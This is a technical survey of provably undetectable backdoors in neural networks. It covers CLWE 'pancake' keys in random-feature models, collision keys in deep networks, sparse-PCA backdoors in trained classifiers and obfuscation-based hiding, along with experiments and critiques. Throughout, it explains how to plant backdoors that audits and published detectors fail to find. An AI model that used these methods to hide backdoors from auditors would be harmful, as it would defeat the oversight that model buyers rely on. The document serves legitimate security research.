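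Anyone who could detect pancakes could also solve this problem by running the detector on only the vectors y whose z is close to ½. If the pairs came from CLWE, these vectors have γ⟨y, u⟩ close to a half-integer, so they are pancakes with key ω = γu. If z was unrelated to y, they are ordinary Gaussian vectors. Bruna and colleagues proved this for values of z near 0, and Goldwasser and colleagues adapted the proof to values near ½.

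CLWE in turn is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which also underlie the four-layer signature check. One is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length or longer by a large factor. Bruna and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm for random CLWE samples would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of these problems on every lattice, including the hardest. The theorem requires γ to be at least 2√n and γ/β to be at most some fixed power of n.

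The central step of the proof uses the dual of a lattice L, which consists of the vectors whose inner product with every vector in L is a whole number. Suppose we have a point t = p + r, where p is an unknown point of the dual lattice and r is a small unknown offset, and we want to find r. For a random vector y from L, ⟨y, t⟩ = ⟨y, p⟩ + ⟨y, r⟩. The first term is a whole number, so ⟨y, r⟩ has the same fractional part as ⟨y, t⟩, which we can compute without knowing r. After we add some noise to blur the grid structure of y, the vector and this fractional part have the form of a CLWE sample whose secret direction is that of r. An algorithm for CLWE therefore lets us find r, and with it p. A quantum procedure that Regev devised in 2005 uses this ability to produce shorter vectors in L. Repeating the two steps gives vectors short enough to solve the original problem.

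Because of the quantum step, this proof assumes that lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) removed that requirement by reducing ordinary Learning With Errors directly to the continuous version (CLWE). The classical guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it bases the hardness of CLWE in n dimensions on lattice problems in only about √n dimensions.

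The key described so far changes every coordinate of the input. To make the change smaller, Goldwasser and colleagues use the pancake distribution in only k randomly chosen coordinates and fill the others with independent normal numbers. With 10,000 input coordinates and k = 100, the key changes 100 of them and has length 2√100 = 20. But the proof then relies on CLWE in 100 dimensions, not 10,000. The theorem still holds asymptotically if k is any fixed root of d, such as √d. At a fixed d, however, reducing k makes the trigger less conspicuous but gives the auditor an easier problem to solve.

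### Why weights and training data do not help the auditor

The undetectability proof follows the same pattern as the argument about random serial numbers. Suppose some efficient auditor can tell backdoored models from honest ones. Given m vectors that are either ordinary Gaussian vectors or pancakes, we could find out which by doing the following:

1. Use the vectors as the first-layer weights of a network.
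2. Draw the phases and train the output weights on the client's data, with the agreed method.
3. Give the auditor the finished model and the training data.

This procedure is identical to honest training if the vectors are ordinary, and it produces exactly what the dishonest trainer produces if they are pancakes. We can therefore use the auditor's verdict on the model to tell where the vectors came from, with the same advantage the auditor has in telling the models apart. No step uses the key, and the data can't help the auditor because the vectors don't depend on it.

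The auditor can already see the random numbers, because they are the first-layer weights. The attack works only if the trainer does not have to prove how the numbers were drawn, so a client can prevent it by supplying them.

### Why spectral tests fail

A spectral test looks for a direction in which a set of vectors varies more or less than it should. Tran, Li and Madry published such a test for backdoors in 2018, and it detects many backdoors that come from poisoned training data. It can detect almost nothing in pancakes. Along one direction, the trainer has replaced a smooth bell curve with narrow, evenly spaced peaks whose heights follow the same curve. With γ = 20, the peaks are 0.05 apart, while the whole curve has a standard deviation of 1, so moving each point to a nearby peak barely changes the mean or the variance.

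Bruna and colleagues calculated that the variance changes by an amount on the order of γ² exp(−πγ²) in their scaling. For γ = 20, that is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Detecting a shift of size δ in a variance takes roughly 1/δ² vectors, here more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the auditor has only one per neuron. The same formula shows why the theorem needs a large γ. If γ grows more slowly than √n, a plain covariance test becomes much faster than exhaustive search, and for very small γ it is practical.

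The failure of spectral tests doesn't establish hardness, because other kinds of algorithm might succeed. For example, CLWE is easy when the samples contain no error (β = 0). The attack uses LLL, a standard algorithm for finding fairly short lattice vectors, to find whole-number multiples of the vectors y that add up to a tiny vector y′. Combining the z values with the same multipliers gives γ⟨y′, u⟩ without any wrapping around, because the true value is far below 1. This is an ordinary linear equation in u, and n such equations determine u. With realistic errors, the attack fails because the multipliers are huge and magnify the errors.

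The trainer therefore has a reason to include the errors, but would otherwise prefer none because a smaller β makes the flips more reliable. The proof allows β to be one over any fixed power of n, which is small enough for the flips to work, but the attack also works when β is exponentially small.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights stay exactly as the trainer drew them. Most neural networks start with random weights, which gradient descent, the usual training procedure, then adjusts over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor can survive those adjustments.

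Frozen random weights also make the trainer's task easier because the honest distribution is simple to describe (independent standard normal numbers). The trainer therefore knows exactly what to imitate, and the proof has an exact distribution to compare against. Nobody has a comparable description of the weights of a trained deep network.

As with the bank's edited applications, anyone who sees one input before and after activation can recover the key, ω. An auditor with such a pair can also prove that the model is backdoored by computing the inner product of ω with each row of first-layer weights. In a model without the backdoor, each inner product has about a one in five chance of falling within 0.1 of a half-integer. If the inner products for all 1,200 neurons of a network fall that close, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

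### An implementation

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction in Python with two standard numerical libraries. Their main test used 1,200 neurons trained on 6,000 examples. Each input had 64 coordinates, and the key involved 10 of them. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean model was 68.4% accurate, so the backdoor did not reduce accuracy, though neither model is a good classifier.

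At first, the key flipped only 87% of predictions. The program had set τ to 0.1, the loosest fit that satisfied its other constraints. Collins and colleagues estimate the possible error in the weighted sum as √m·τ, which is about 3.5 here, far too large to guarantee a flip. Lowering τ to 0.001 reduced the estimate to 0.035, and the key then flipped at least 99.8% of predictions. They also tested other sizes, up to 128 input coordinates with 40 changed by the key, and with τ = 0.001 the key flipped at least 99.9% of predictions every time.

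They then looked for differences between the backdoored and the clean model with six tests. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as detection.

| Test | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Whether the first-layer weights follow a normal distribution | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | The same, by another method | p = 0.178 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | Directions of unusual variance in the weights | No outliers |
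| Raw outputs | Distribution of the weighted sums | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | How often the model predicts each class | p = 0.737 |
| Margins | Shape of the distribution of confidence | p = 0.306 |

These results add little to the theorem. With 10 secret coordinates, γ is about 6.3, and Bruna and colleagues' formula puts the change in variance below 10⁻⁵⁰, so the search for unusual variance had almost no chance of succeeding. None of the six tests is an attack on CLWE, such as lattice reduction, to which a small instance would be most vulnerable. Collins and colleagues say that the sizes they used have no cryptographic significance.

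To check that the tests weren't passing because they were too weak, they also compared two clean models, and again nothing crossed the threshold. This result, which they found reassuring, shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms. Showing that a test can detect a backdoor would require running it on a model whose backdoor is known to be detectable, for example one with a very small γ.

The trial shows that planting the backdoor takes only ordinary numerical code, without cryptographic software. It also led Collins and colleagues to point out a risk for the attacker. The key holder adds the same offset every time, so a company that logs submitted inputs might notice it recurring, even though its model would pass any efficient inspection.

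### An outsider can do better

Collins and colleagues also tried a random fake key, which flipped about 49% of predictions. They take the gap between this rate and the real key's as the sign of a working backdoor. But 49% is high enough that someone without the key who can run the model could try random offsets on an input until one flips the answer. If the attempts were independent, the chance of ten failing in a row would be less than 0.2%.

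This fits Christ and Gunn's observation, reported by Bogdanov and colleagues, that the backdoor's strength is below one. For a backdoor that flips labels, the natural counterpart of strength is whether an outsider can get the same flip with a smaller change.

The kernel may explain why an outsider can flip the answer. Averaged over the random vectors g, the correlation between the features of x and those of x + δ is exp(−2π²‖δ‖²), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. The correlation is 0.82 at a length of 0.1 and 0.007 at 0.5. After a change of length 0.5 in almost any direction, the new features are almost uncorrelated with the old ones, and the new label is close to a coin toss. The key in the main trial has length 2√10, or about 6.3, so an outsider who makes a few random changes of length 0.5 can expect to flip the answer with a change less than a tenth as long as the key. Rescaling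 the inputs doesn't help the key holder, because the key has to be rescaled with them.

The figure of about √d for natural adversarial examples is a general geometric bound. Classifiers made of rapidly oscillating cosines are much more fragile than this bound suggests, so comparing the key with √d makes the key look misleadingly small.

The undetectability proof still holds, and the key holder still has one real advantage. They know a single offset that works on nearly every input, so they don't need to run the model. If CLWE is hard, nobody can efficiently find such an offset from the weights alone, because finding it would expose the backdoor. In the bank example, a customer with the key gets a loan on the first attempt, while one with neither the key nor the model might have to submit several altered applications.

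The criticism does weaken the argument that undetectable backdoors make robustness impossible to certify from the finished model. That argument depends on a training method whose honest models are robust, and training with random Fourier features is not one. If an outsider's search finds small adversarial changes in backdoored models, it must find them about equally often in honest models, since otherwise the search would detect the backdoor. The honest models were therefore never robust to changes of that size.

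### A version for random ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second construction to show that the approach doesn't depend on cosines. The first layer again consists of frozen random vectors g, but each neuron now outputs ReLU(⟨g, x⟩). The classifier averages these outputs and outputs 1 if the average exceeds a threshold chosen from the data.

The backdoor key is a vector ν of length 1 with only k nonzero coordinates. The dishonest trainer draws each g from a normal distribution whose variance along ν is 1 + θ instead of 1. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds a multiple of the key, λν, to the input. This increases the spread of the inner products. Because ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative values to zero, a larger spread raises the average, so the key can change the answer from −1 to 1 but not the reverse.

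If ⟨g, x⟩ has standard deviation σ, the average ReLU output is σ/√(2π). For an input of length 1, σ is 1 and the average is about 0.40. If θ = 1, λ = 2 and x is at right angles to ν, the variance rises to 1 + 2² × 2 = 9, so σ is 3 and the average is about 1.20, well above any sensible threshold.

Someone without the key can get the same result by tripling every coordinate of x. This adds 2x, which also has length 2, and triples every ReLU output, so the average again rises to 1.20. The key's only advantage in this example is that it leaves most coordinates unchanged. Checking the input's length would catch both changes, because the construction assumes that ordinary inputs have length 1, and neither altered input does. The classifier is also hardly useful, since every ordinary input gives an average close to 0.40. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction as an illustration and say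 they made no effort to optimise it.

Its undetectability relies on *sparse principal component analysis* (sparse PCA). Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. The sparse problem here is to decide whether a set of random vectors has a hidden direction of extra variance with few nonzero coordinates. Unlike pancakes, these vectors carry a spectral signal, but noise can hide it. With 10,000 vectors in 10,000 dimensions, the measured variance of data with no hidden direction ranges from almost 0 to about 4, depending on the direction, so a direction whose true variance is 2 doesn't stand out.

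The trainer also has to hide the key from a cruder test, which measures the variance of each coordinate separately. If θ = 1 and the key has k = 10 equal nonzero entries, those coordinates have variance 1.1. An estimate from 10,000 vectors is accurate to about 0.014, so an auditor would spot them. With k = 400, the variance is 1.0025, and the difference is too small for the test to detect. The published sketch allows k to be any fixed power of d below √d (100 in this example) with a constant θ, which includes cases that this test would catch. A sound version would need a larger k or a smaller θ.

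In a suitable range of parameters, sparse PCA is hard if the *planted clique* problem is. That problem is to tell whether someone has taken a random graph, in which each pair of n points is joined with probability one half, and joined k of the points all to each other. In a graph of 10,000 points, the largest such group to arise by chance has about 20 members, so an exhaustive search would find a planted group of 50. But computer scientists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can detect the planted group when k grows more slowly than √n. This conjecture covers only random instances. CLWE has a better foundation, because breaking it on random instances would also solve lattice problems in their hardest cases.

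## Backdoors in deep networks

The random-feature backdoors work only in networks with one hidden layer, and an outsider can often do better than the key holder. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues overcame both problems for a class of networks with many layers. However, their key only lets its holder change an input while leaving the output almost exactly as it was, not choose the output.

Two different inputs with nearly the same output form a *collision*. A photo-matching service, for example, may turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treat two pictures as the same if their embeddings are close. Someone who can make collisions can make the service accept an altered picture as the original. In the bank example, the firm could use this kind of key to edit an application without changing its score, but not to turn a refusal into an approval.

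### Which networks qualify

The construction covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. The entries of A are independent standard normal numbers, and training never changes them.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by much.
- The inputs are integers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

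Random matrices like A are a standard tool for compressing data. Up to a fixed scaling, they roughly preserve the lengths of any small set of vectors chosen in advance, a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984). Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) point out in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* that this guarantee fails for a vector chosen after seeing the matrix. Because A has more columns than rows, some nonzero vector z satisfies Az = 0, and anyone who has A can find z with ordinary linear algebra.

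This is why the inputs must be integers. If they could be any real numbers, anyone could add such a z to an input and get a perfect collision. But linear algebra produces solutions with fractional entries, and rounding them to integers spoils the cancellation.

The condition on later layers excludes many common designs. An ordinary ReLU creates collisions because it sends every negative number to zero, so the networks here use a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. The later layers also can't reduce the number of coordinates, which rules out a typical classifier that ends with ten numbers for ten classes. These restrictions ensure that any collision in the whole network is already a near-collision in A, where a hardness proof applies. In a network without these restrictions, the key would usually still work, but outsiders might find other collisions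 in the later layers.

### Choosing the secret before the matrix

The trainer picks a secret vector z whose n entries are each randomly +1 or −1. They then draw each row of A from the normal distribution, restricted to rows whose inner product with z is almost zero. The rest of the training is unchanged.

A row of four weights shows how little this alters. Suppose an honest draw gives (1.2, −0.4, 0.7, 0.5) and z is (1, 1, −1, 1). The inner product is 0.6. Subtracting 0.15 times z gives (1.05, −0.55, 0.85, 0.35), whose inner product with z is zero. With n = 10,000, the inner product of an honest row with z is typically about 100 in size, and spreading the correction over 10,000 weights changes each one by only about 0.01. (The real procedure aims for a tiny random number instead of exactly zero.)

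The key holder activates the backdoor on an input x by adding z to it. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the later layers receive almost the same numbers as they do for x alone. A random change of the same size would move each of the first layer's outputs by about 100.

### Why the matrix still looks random

How close to zero the trainer can push Az depends on how close it already gets for some sign vector z when A is an honest matrix. For a fixed sign vector z and a random A, each entry of Az, divided by √n, is standard normal, so it lies within a small distance κ of zero with probability roughly κ. All m entries do so with probability roughly κᵐ. There are 2ⁿ sign vectors, so an honest matrix has about 2ⁿκᵐ for which this happens. That number is 1 when κ = 2^(−n/m).

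If the trainer pushes Az far below this level, an auditor with unlimited time can search all the sign vectors, find one that makes Az too small to be explained by chance, and conclude that somebody planted it. Matrices with no planted vector also have sign vectors that bring Az down to about this level.

The backdoored matrices still don't follow exactly the honest distribution. A matrix with many solutions can arise from many choices of z, so the trainer's procedure produces it more often. Suppose only two matrices were possible, equally likely in honest training, and one had 90 solutions and the other 110. The backdoored procedure would produce them with probabilities of 45% and 55%, a total variation distance of 0.05 from the honest distribution. Undetectability therefore depends on how much the number of solutions varies between matrices.

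Bogdanov and colleagues bound this variation by considering pairs of sign vectors. If two sign vectors agree in exactly half their positions, whether one is a solution is independent of whether the other is. Otherwise, the probability that both are solutions is higher by a factor of at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2), where ρ is their inner product divided by n. For a typical pair, ρ² is about 1/n, so the factor is about 1 + m/(2n). Pairs that agree almost everywhere have a much larger factor but are too rare to affect the total much. The relative variance of the number of solutions is therefore of order m/n, and the distance between the two distributions is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

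Older cryptographic constructions avoid most of this work because they use integers modulo q, and the symmetry of that arithmetic keeps the number of solutions the same or nearly the same for every instance. Neural networks lack that symmetry because they compute with real numbers, where nearby inputs give nearby outputs.

The bound is nearly exact, because the quick test mentioned earlier, which sums the squares of all the first-layer weights, comes close to it. An honest row contributes n on average, but a backdoored row contributes about n − 1 because it cannot vary along z. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the expected total falls from 1,000,000 to 999,900, while random variation is about 1,400. An auditor using this test on a single model will be right about 51.4% of the time. Unlimited computing power can increase this advantage over guessing by at most a logarithmic factor.

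### Why outsiders can't find a collision

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, honest matrices have sign vectors for which κ is around 10⁻³⁰. The best efficient algorithm known, by Bansal and Spencer, reaches only about √(m/n), or 0.1. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that this gap is unavoidable if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Suppose some efficient solver beat √(m/n) by even a small power of n/m. Given any lattice in m dimensions, described by a set of long vectors, we could use the solver to find shorter ones:

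1. Draw n random points from a bell curve wide enough that their positions within the repeating cells of the lattice are almost uniform.
2. Write each point's position within its cell as m fractions. These form an m-by-n matrix of random numbers that reveals nothing about the lattice.
3. Use the solver to find signs that make the signed sum of the columns almost zero.
4. Apply the same signs to the original points. Their signed sum lies close to a lattice point, and that point is nearer the origin than the long vectors we started with.

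Repeating this with the shorter vectors eventually solves the lattice problem. (An extra adjustment makes the numbers normal instead of uniform.)

This argument covers vectors of signs, but the difference between two inputs can be any list of small integers. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss (2025)*, by Bogdanov, Rosen, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, proves the hardness result for that case. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's proof also requires n to grow like m raised to some fixed power greater than one. They leave open the case where n/m stays fixed.

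The hardness results concern honest matrices, but the outsider has a backdoored one. A total variation distance of 0.1 isn't enough to extend the results to backdoored matrices, since an outsider might succeed on a tenth of them and on no honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore prove closeness in a stricter sense, using the Rényi divergence. This closeness implies that an outsider who succeeds on backdoored matrices with probability p succeeds on honest ones with probability at least about p². So if the probability of success is negligible on honest matrices, it is also negligible on backdoored ones.

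### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem says that anyone can modify an efficient training algorithm that meets the three conditions so that it also outputs a key z. It gives two bounds, stated here without constants and minor factors:

- The total variation distance between complete descriptions of honest and backdoored models is at most √(m/n).
- If lattice problems are hard, the backdoor strength is at least 2^(n/m) ÷ (√(nm) × D), where D is the distortion of the later layers, meaning the most they can stretch any distance divided by the least.

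With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the bound on strength is about 10²⁷ ÷ D. But D can grow quickly with depth. A leaky ReLU with a constant of 0.01 can multiply D by 100 at every layer, even if the layer's weights preserve distances exactly. Ten layers reduce the guaranteed strength to about 10⁷, and fourteen reduce it to less than 1. The real strength may be much greater, because this calculation assumes the worst distortion at every layer.

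### Honest models have collisions too

Every backdoored model contains a z that gives collisions for all inputs. Honest models have almost the same distribution, so almost all of them must contain one too. The only difference is that somebody knows the backdoored model's z, so an auditor can't find anything in that model that an honest one lacks.

In the serial-number example, a working trigger proved that the model was backdoored. Here, a collision exists whether or not the model is backdoored, but finding one once the matrix is fixed is infeasible. Anyone who can produce one therefore almost certainly chose z before the matrix.

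Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using the backdoor to prove a model's origin. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check it by querying the model on z and on the all-zero input to see whether the outputs nearly match. A thief who has every weight still can't find a valid z. Revealing z works as proof only once, because everyone then knows it. To prove ownership repeatedly, the trainer could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that the trainer knows z without revealing it.

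The theorem doesn't guarantee that this mark will survive tampering, and the mark looks easy to damage. With n = 10,000, adding random noise of about 1% to each first-layer weight would raise the entries of Az to about 1, too large for the lattice proof to rule out a forgery. Rounding the weights to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, would have a similar effect. Either change would also take away most of a malicious key holder's power.

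Like the random-feature key, z is replicable. Because z is fixed, the key holder can't choose which two inputs collide. They can disguise a picture by adding a particular pattern of noise, but they can't make one person's face match another's.

### Two small experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, to show that a network can meet the conditions and still learn something. The model's frozen first layer reduces each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models.

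To make the effect visible, they added a scaled-up z to the pictures. They first made all the pictures greyer to keep the altered pixels within the allowed range, and this reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. In the published example, a boot with the pattern added is much closer to the original boot in the embedding than another picture of a boot is.

The theorem guarantees very little at this size. The value of √(256/784) is about 0.57, and the sum-of-squares test alone would have an advantage of about 0.16. The bound on strength is no better, because 2^(784/256) is only about 8 and the formula divides it by about 448. Bogdanov and colleagues leave estimating the distance precisely to future work.

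They also tested how well outsiders can search for collisions in a single layer with n = 100. One method picks the shortest column of A. The other two, Cool and KernelRound, come from *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, and the results are the best of 100 runs. The table gives the length of Az, apparently divided by √n.

| Rows (m) | Planted z | Shortest column | Cool | KernelRound |
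|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

These figures suggest a strength of roughly 10⁹, but the planted values are far too small for the theorem to apply. An honest matrix with 10 rows would have less than a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of containing such a good sign vector, so an auditor with unlimited time could recognise the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and think it plausible that efficient auditors still couldn't recognise it, but have no proof.

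If the trainer planted z at the level 2^(−n/m) instead, the lengths on the same scale would be about 0.002, 0.08 and 0.3 for the three rows of the table. The key holder would then beat the best search by a factor of about 17 with m = 10, roughly tie with m = 20, and lose to two of the three methods with m = 30. At these sizes, the trainer must choose between a very strong backdoor and the statistical guarantee.

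A very small planted value can also let the LLL algorithm find z, by making z an unusually short vector in a lattice. In tests with up to 50 columns and n = (10/3)m, LLL failed as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make LLL fail in larger cases.

### Sparse secrets in trained classifiers

The models people download usually have weights that all come from training. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues tried to extend undetectability to such models. Their attacker takes a trained image classifier and alters only its final, fully connected layers before publishing it. Adding one faint, fixed pattern to almost any picture should then make the model choose a class that the attacker picked in advance, which is much more direct control than a collision gives.

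Nobody can describe the distribution of trained weights, so Choudhary and colleagues use the trained weights plus random noise as their clean reference. The backdoored model adds the same kind of noise, but with extra variance along a secret sparse direction. Telling the two apart is a version of sparse PCA, the problem whose assumed hardness also makes the random ReLU backdoor undetectable.

The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. To show that the reference is clean, it also assumes that the original classifier scores its top class clearly above the others on nearly all ordinary pictures, and that the noise is too small to overturn that margin. Under these assumptions, an efficient auditor's advantage shrinks to zero as the layers get wider, even if the auditor has the original weights. As with the random ReLU backdoor, the proof doesn't show that this advantage is negligible, because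 the conjecture behind the hardness of sparse PCA isn't strong enough.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that the noisy reference isn't a naturally occurring distribution. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that it doesn't need to be. The noisy models behave like the original, so a sound detector has to accept them, and it must then accept the backdoored ones too. That holds for a detector that must never reject a clean model. But as with the serial numbers, a buyer can reject both noisy and backdoored models, and loses little by doing so if honest sellers don't add noise.

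### What the classifier tests measured

Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three sets of pictures, with ten random seeds for each combination. The noisy reference classified between 97.17% and 99.97% of test pictures the same way as the original, which supports the claim that it is clean. The table shows how the backdoored models performed. "Success" is how often the model assigned pictures with the pattern to the attacker's class.

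| Pictures | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
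| | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Accuracy alone shows that some of these models aren't undetectable in the theorem's sense. The reference versions of ResNet-18 are as accurate as the originals, while the backdoored versions are 7 to 9 points worse on average. An auditor with test pictures could often tell them apart by counting mistakes.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because the tested backdoors are much stronger than it allows. For ResNet-18, the theorem requires the ratio of extra variance to noise variance to be well below about 0.8k, where k is the number of nonzero entries in the secret direction. The experiments used ratios between 419k and 1,164k. At that strength, the planted change to each affected column of weights has at least 18 times the total variance of the noise meant to hide it. An auditor with the original weights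 could subtract them and find the secret direction with a standard calculation. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the ratio doesn't grow with layer width, so it is compatible with the theorem's requirement for very wide layers, but this doesn't make the tested models undetectable.

They also ran three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, and 0.12 overall. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model or none. UNICORN reached an advantage of 0.5 in two of the nine settings but was close to useless in others.

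Choudhary and colleagues compare these averages with a baseline of zero for random guessing. That baseline is too low because they take the absolute difference between two detection rates, each based on ten models, so chance alone makes the average positive. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16. Neural Cleanse therefore did no better than guessing, but UNICORN may have. The results show that these three tools are poor at finding this backdoor, which is a much weaker finding than that no efficient test can find it.

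After 20 passes of further training on a small set of clean pictures, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was still above 99% for the ConvNet and the Vision Transformer. But for ResNet-18 on SVHN, it fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

### Using directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues give up the proof of undetectability so that they don't need the artificial reference. They also alter a trained ResNet or Vision Transformer, but they do it by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture that an auditor can't distinguish this change from ordinary learning if the auditor has no clean model for comparison and can't train one.

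In their results, how much the backdoor contributed to the attack varied between tasks. For one pair of blood-cell types, their input pattern never fooled the clean Vision Transformer but fooled the altered one 89% of the time. For pictures of cars that the attacker wanted classified as trucks, the pattern fooled the clean model 91% of the time and the altered one 95%, so the backdoor added only four percentage points to the success rate of an ordinary adversarial example.

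Eggen and colleagues think that proving undetectability for such models would probably require the missing description of how trained weights are distributed.

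## Hiding a backdoor by obfuscating the whole model

The weight-access proofs so far all rely on an exact description of some of the honest weights, which is available either because training never changes those weights or because the trainer adds a known kind of noise. Kalavasis and colleagues don't need such a description. Their attacker can train any network by any method, and the key holder can choose the output. But they assume that honest firms apply indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to every model before releasing it.

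The honest procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network by any method.
2. Convert it into a Boolean circuit, which computes with bits and uses only the operations "and", "or" and "not".
3. Obfuscate the circuit.
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a network and release that.

A dishonest firm does the same, but between steps 2 and 3 it adds a branch to the circuit. The branch has no effect on ordinary inputs but determines the output when the input contains the right secret.

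### What iO guarantees

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm that takes a circuit, makes some random choices, and outputs another circuit. It must meet two conditions:

- The new circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
- If two circuits have the same number of gates, the same input and output lengths, and the same output on every input, then no efficient algorithm can tell an obfuscation of one from an obfuscation of the other, except with negligible advantage.

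Cryptographers first hoped for a guarantee stronger than iO, called virtual black-box obfuscation, where having the obfuscated program is no more useful than being able to query it. No method can achieve this for every program, as Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues recount in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), so cryptographers turned to iO.

An obfuscator that is too slow to use shows how little iO has to hide. Given a circuit, it searches all circuits of the same size that compute the same function and outputs the first in alphabetical order. Two circuits that meet the conditions above produce the same output, so nobody can tell which one was obfuscated. The output keeps no trace of how the programmer wrote the circuit, but it is an ordinary circuit that anyone can read, so it hides nothing about what the circuit computes. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based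 Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) cites this method as proof that iO is possible if efficiency doesn't matter.

The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) covers only circuits that agree on every input. A backdoored circuit disagrees with the clean one on its triggers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to that pair. Goldwasser and colleagues remarked in 2022 that iO's guarantees aren't strong enough to make a backdoor undetectable to someone who can see the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this by comparing both circuits with a third one.

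The requirement of equal size matters too. A branch adds gates, so honest firms have to pad their clean circuits with idle gates to match the size of a backdoored one. The published proof applies the definition without mentioning this step. Padding is routine in cryptography, but here it means that every honest model has to include enough spare room for a backdoor. (Without the padding, a dishonest firm would have to make room by simplifying the rest of the circuit without changing what it computes.)

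### From network to circuit and back

Circuits take bits, while networks take real numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore show how to convert each into the other, for networks whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1.

To turn a network into a circuit, the firm keeps the first p binary digits of each input coordinate and compiles the network's arithmetic into gates. Dropping the other digits changes each coordinate by less than 2⁻ᵖ. If the network never stretches distances by more than a factor L, its output changes by at most L/2ᵖ. With L = 1,000 and p = 20, the output changes by less than 0.001.

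Converting the circuit back into a ReLU network is harder because the network has to read the bits of a real number. The gates themselves are simple. On bits, "and" is the smaller of two numbers, "or" is the larger, and "not" is 1 − a. ReLUs can compute all of these, since the larger of a and b is a + ReLU(b − a). But the first binary digit of a real number jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and a ReLU network's output is continuous, so very close to 0.5 the network produces a value between 0 and 1. Values of this kind exposed the keys of the ReLU ciphers described earlier.

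To solve this, the network evaluates the circuit on 2n + 1 copies of the input, where n is the number of coordinates. It shifts each copy up by a slightly different amount, always less than one unit of the last digit. The shifts are spaced so that each coordinate comes too close to a jump in at most one copy. The network therefore reads all the bits correctly in at least n + 1 copies. It outputs the median of the 2n + 1 answers, which lies within the range of the correct ones. For a picture with 784 pixels, the released network contains 1,569 copies of the obfuscated circuit.

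The error bound for this conversion assumes that nearby inputs get similar outputs, which is false right next to a trigger, but Kalavasis and colleagues apply it there anyway. The backdoor still works because a trigger has exactly p digits in each coordinate, and all but one of the shifted copies read such an input correctly.

Neither conversion can help the auditor, because both are public procedures and anyone with the obfuscated circuit could build the network from it. So if no efficient algorithm can tell two obfuscated circuits apart, none can tell apart the networks built from them, even by submitting in-between values.

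### Why a hard puzzle is not enough

Kalavasis and colleagues introduce their branch with a simpler idea that fails. A satisfiability puzzle is a logical formula with many true-or-false variables, and the question is whether any assignment of values makes it true. Suppose the firm puts such a formula into every model. Any solution to the formula is a backdoor key, so a model whose formula has no solution has no backdoor. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve all such puzzles, so it may seem that no auditor could tell the two kinds of model apart.

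The trouble is the order of the quantifiers. The belief about satisfiability is that

*for every efficient algorithm, there is a formula that it gets wrong.*

Undetectability requires that

*there is a way of choosing formulas that defeats every efficient algorithm.*

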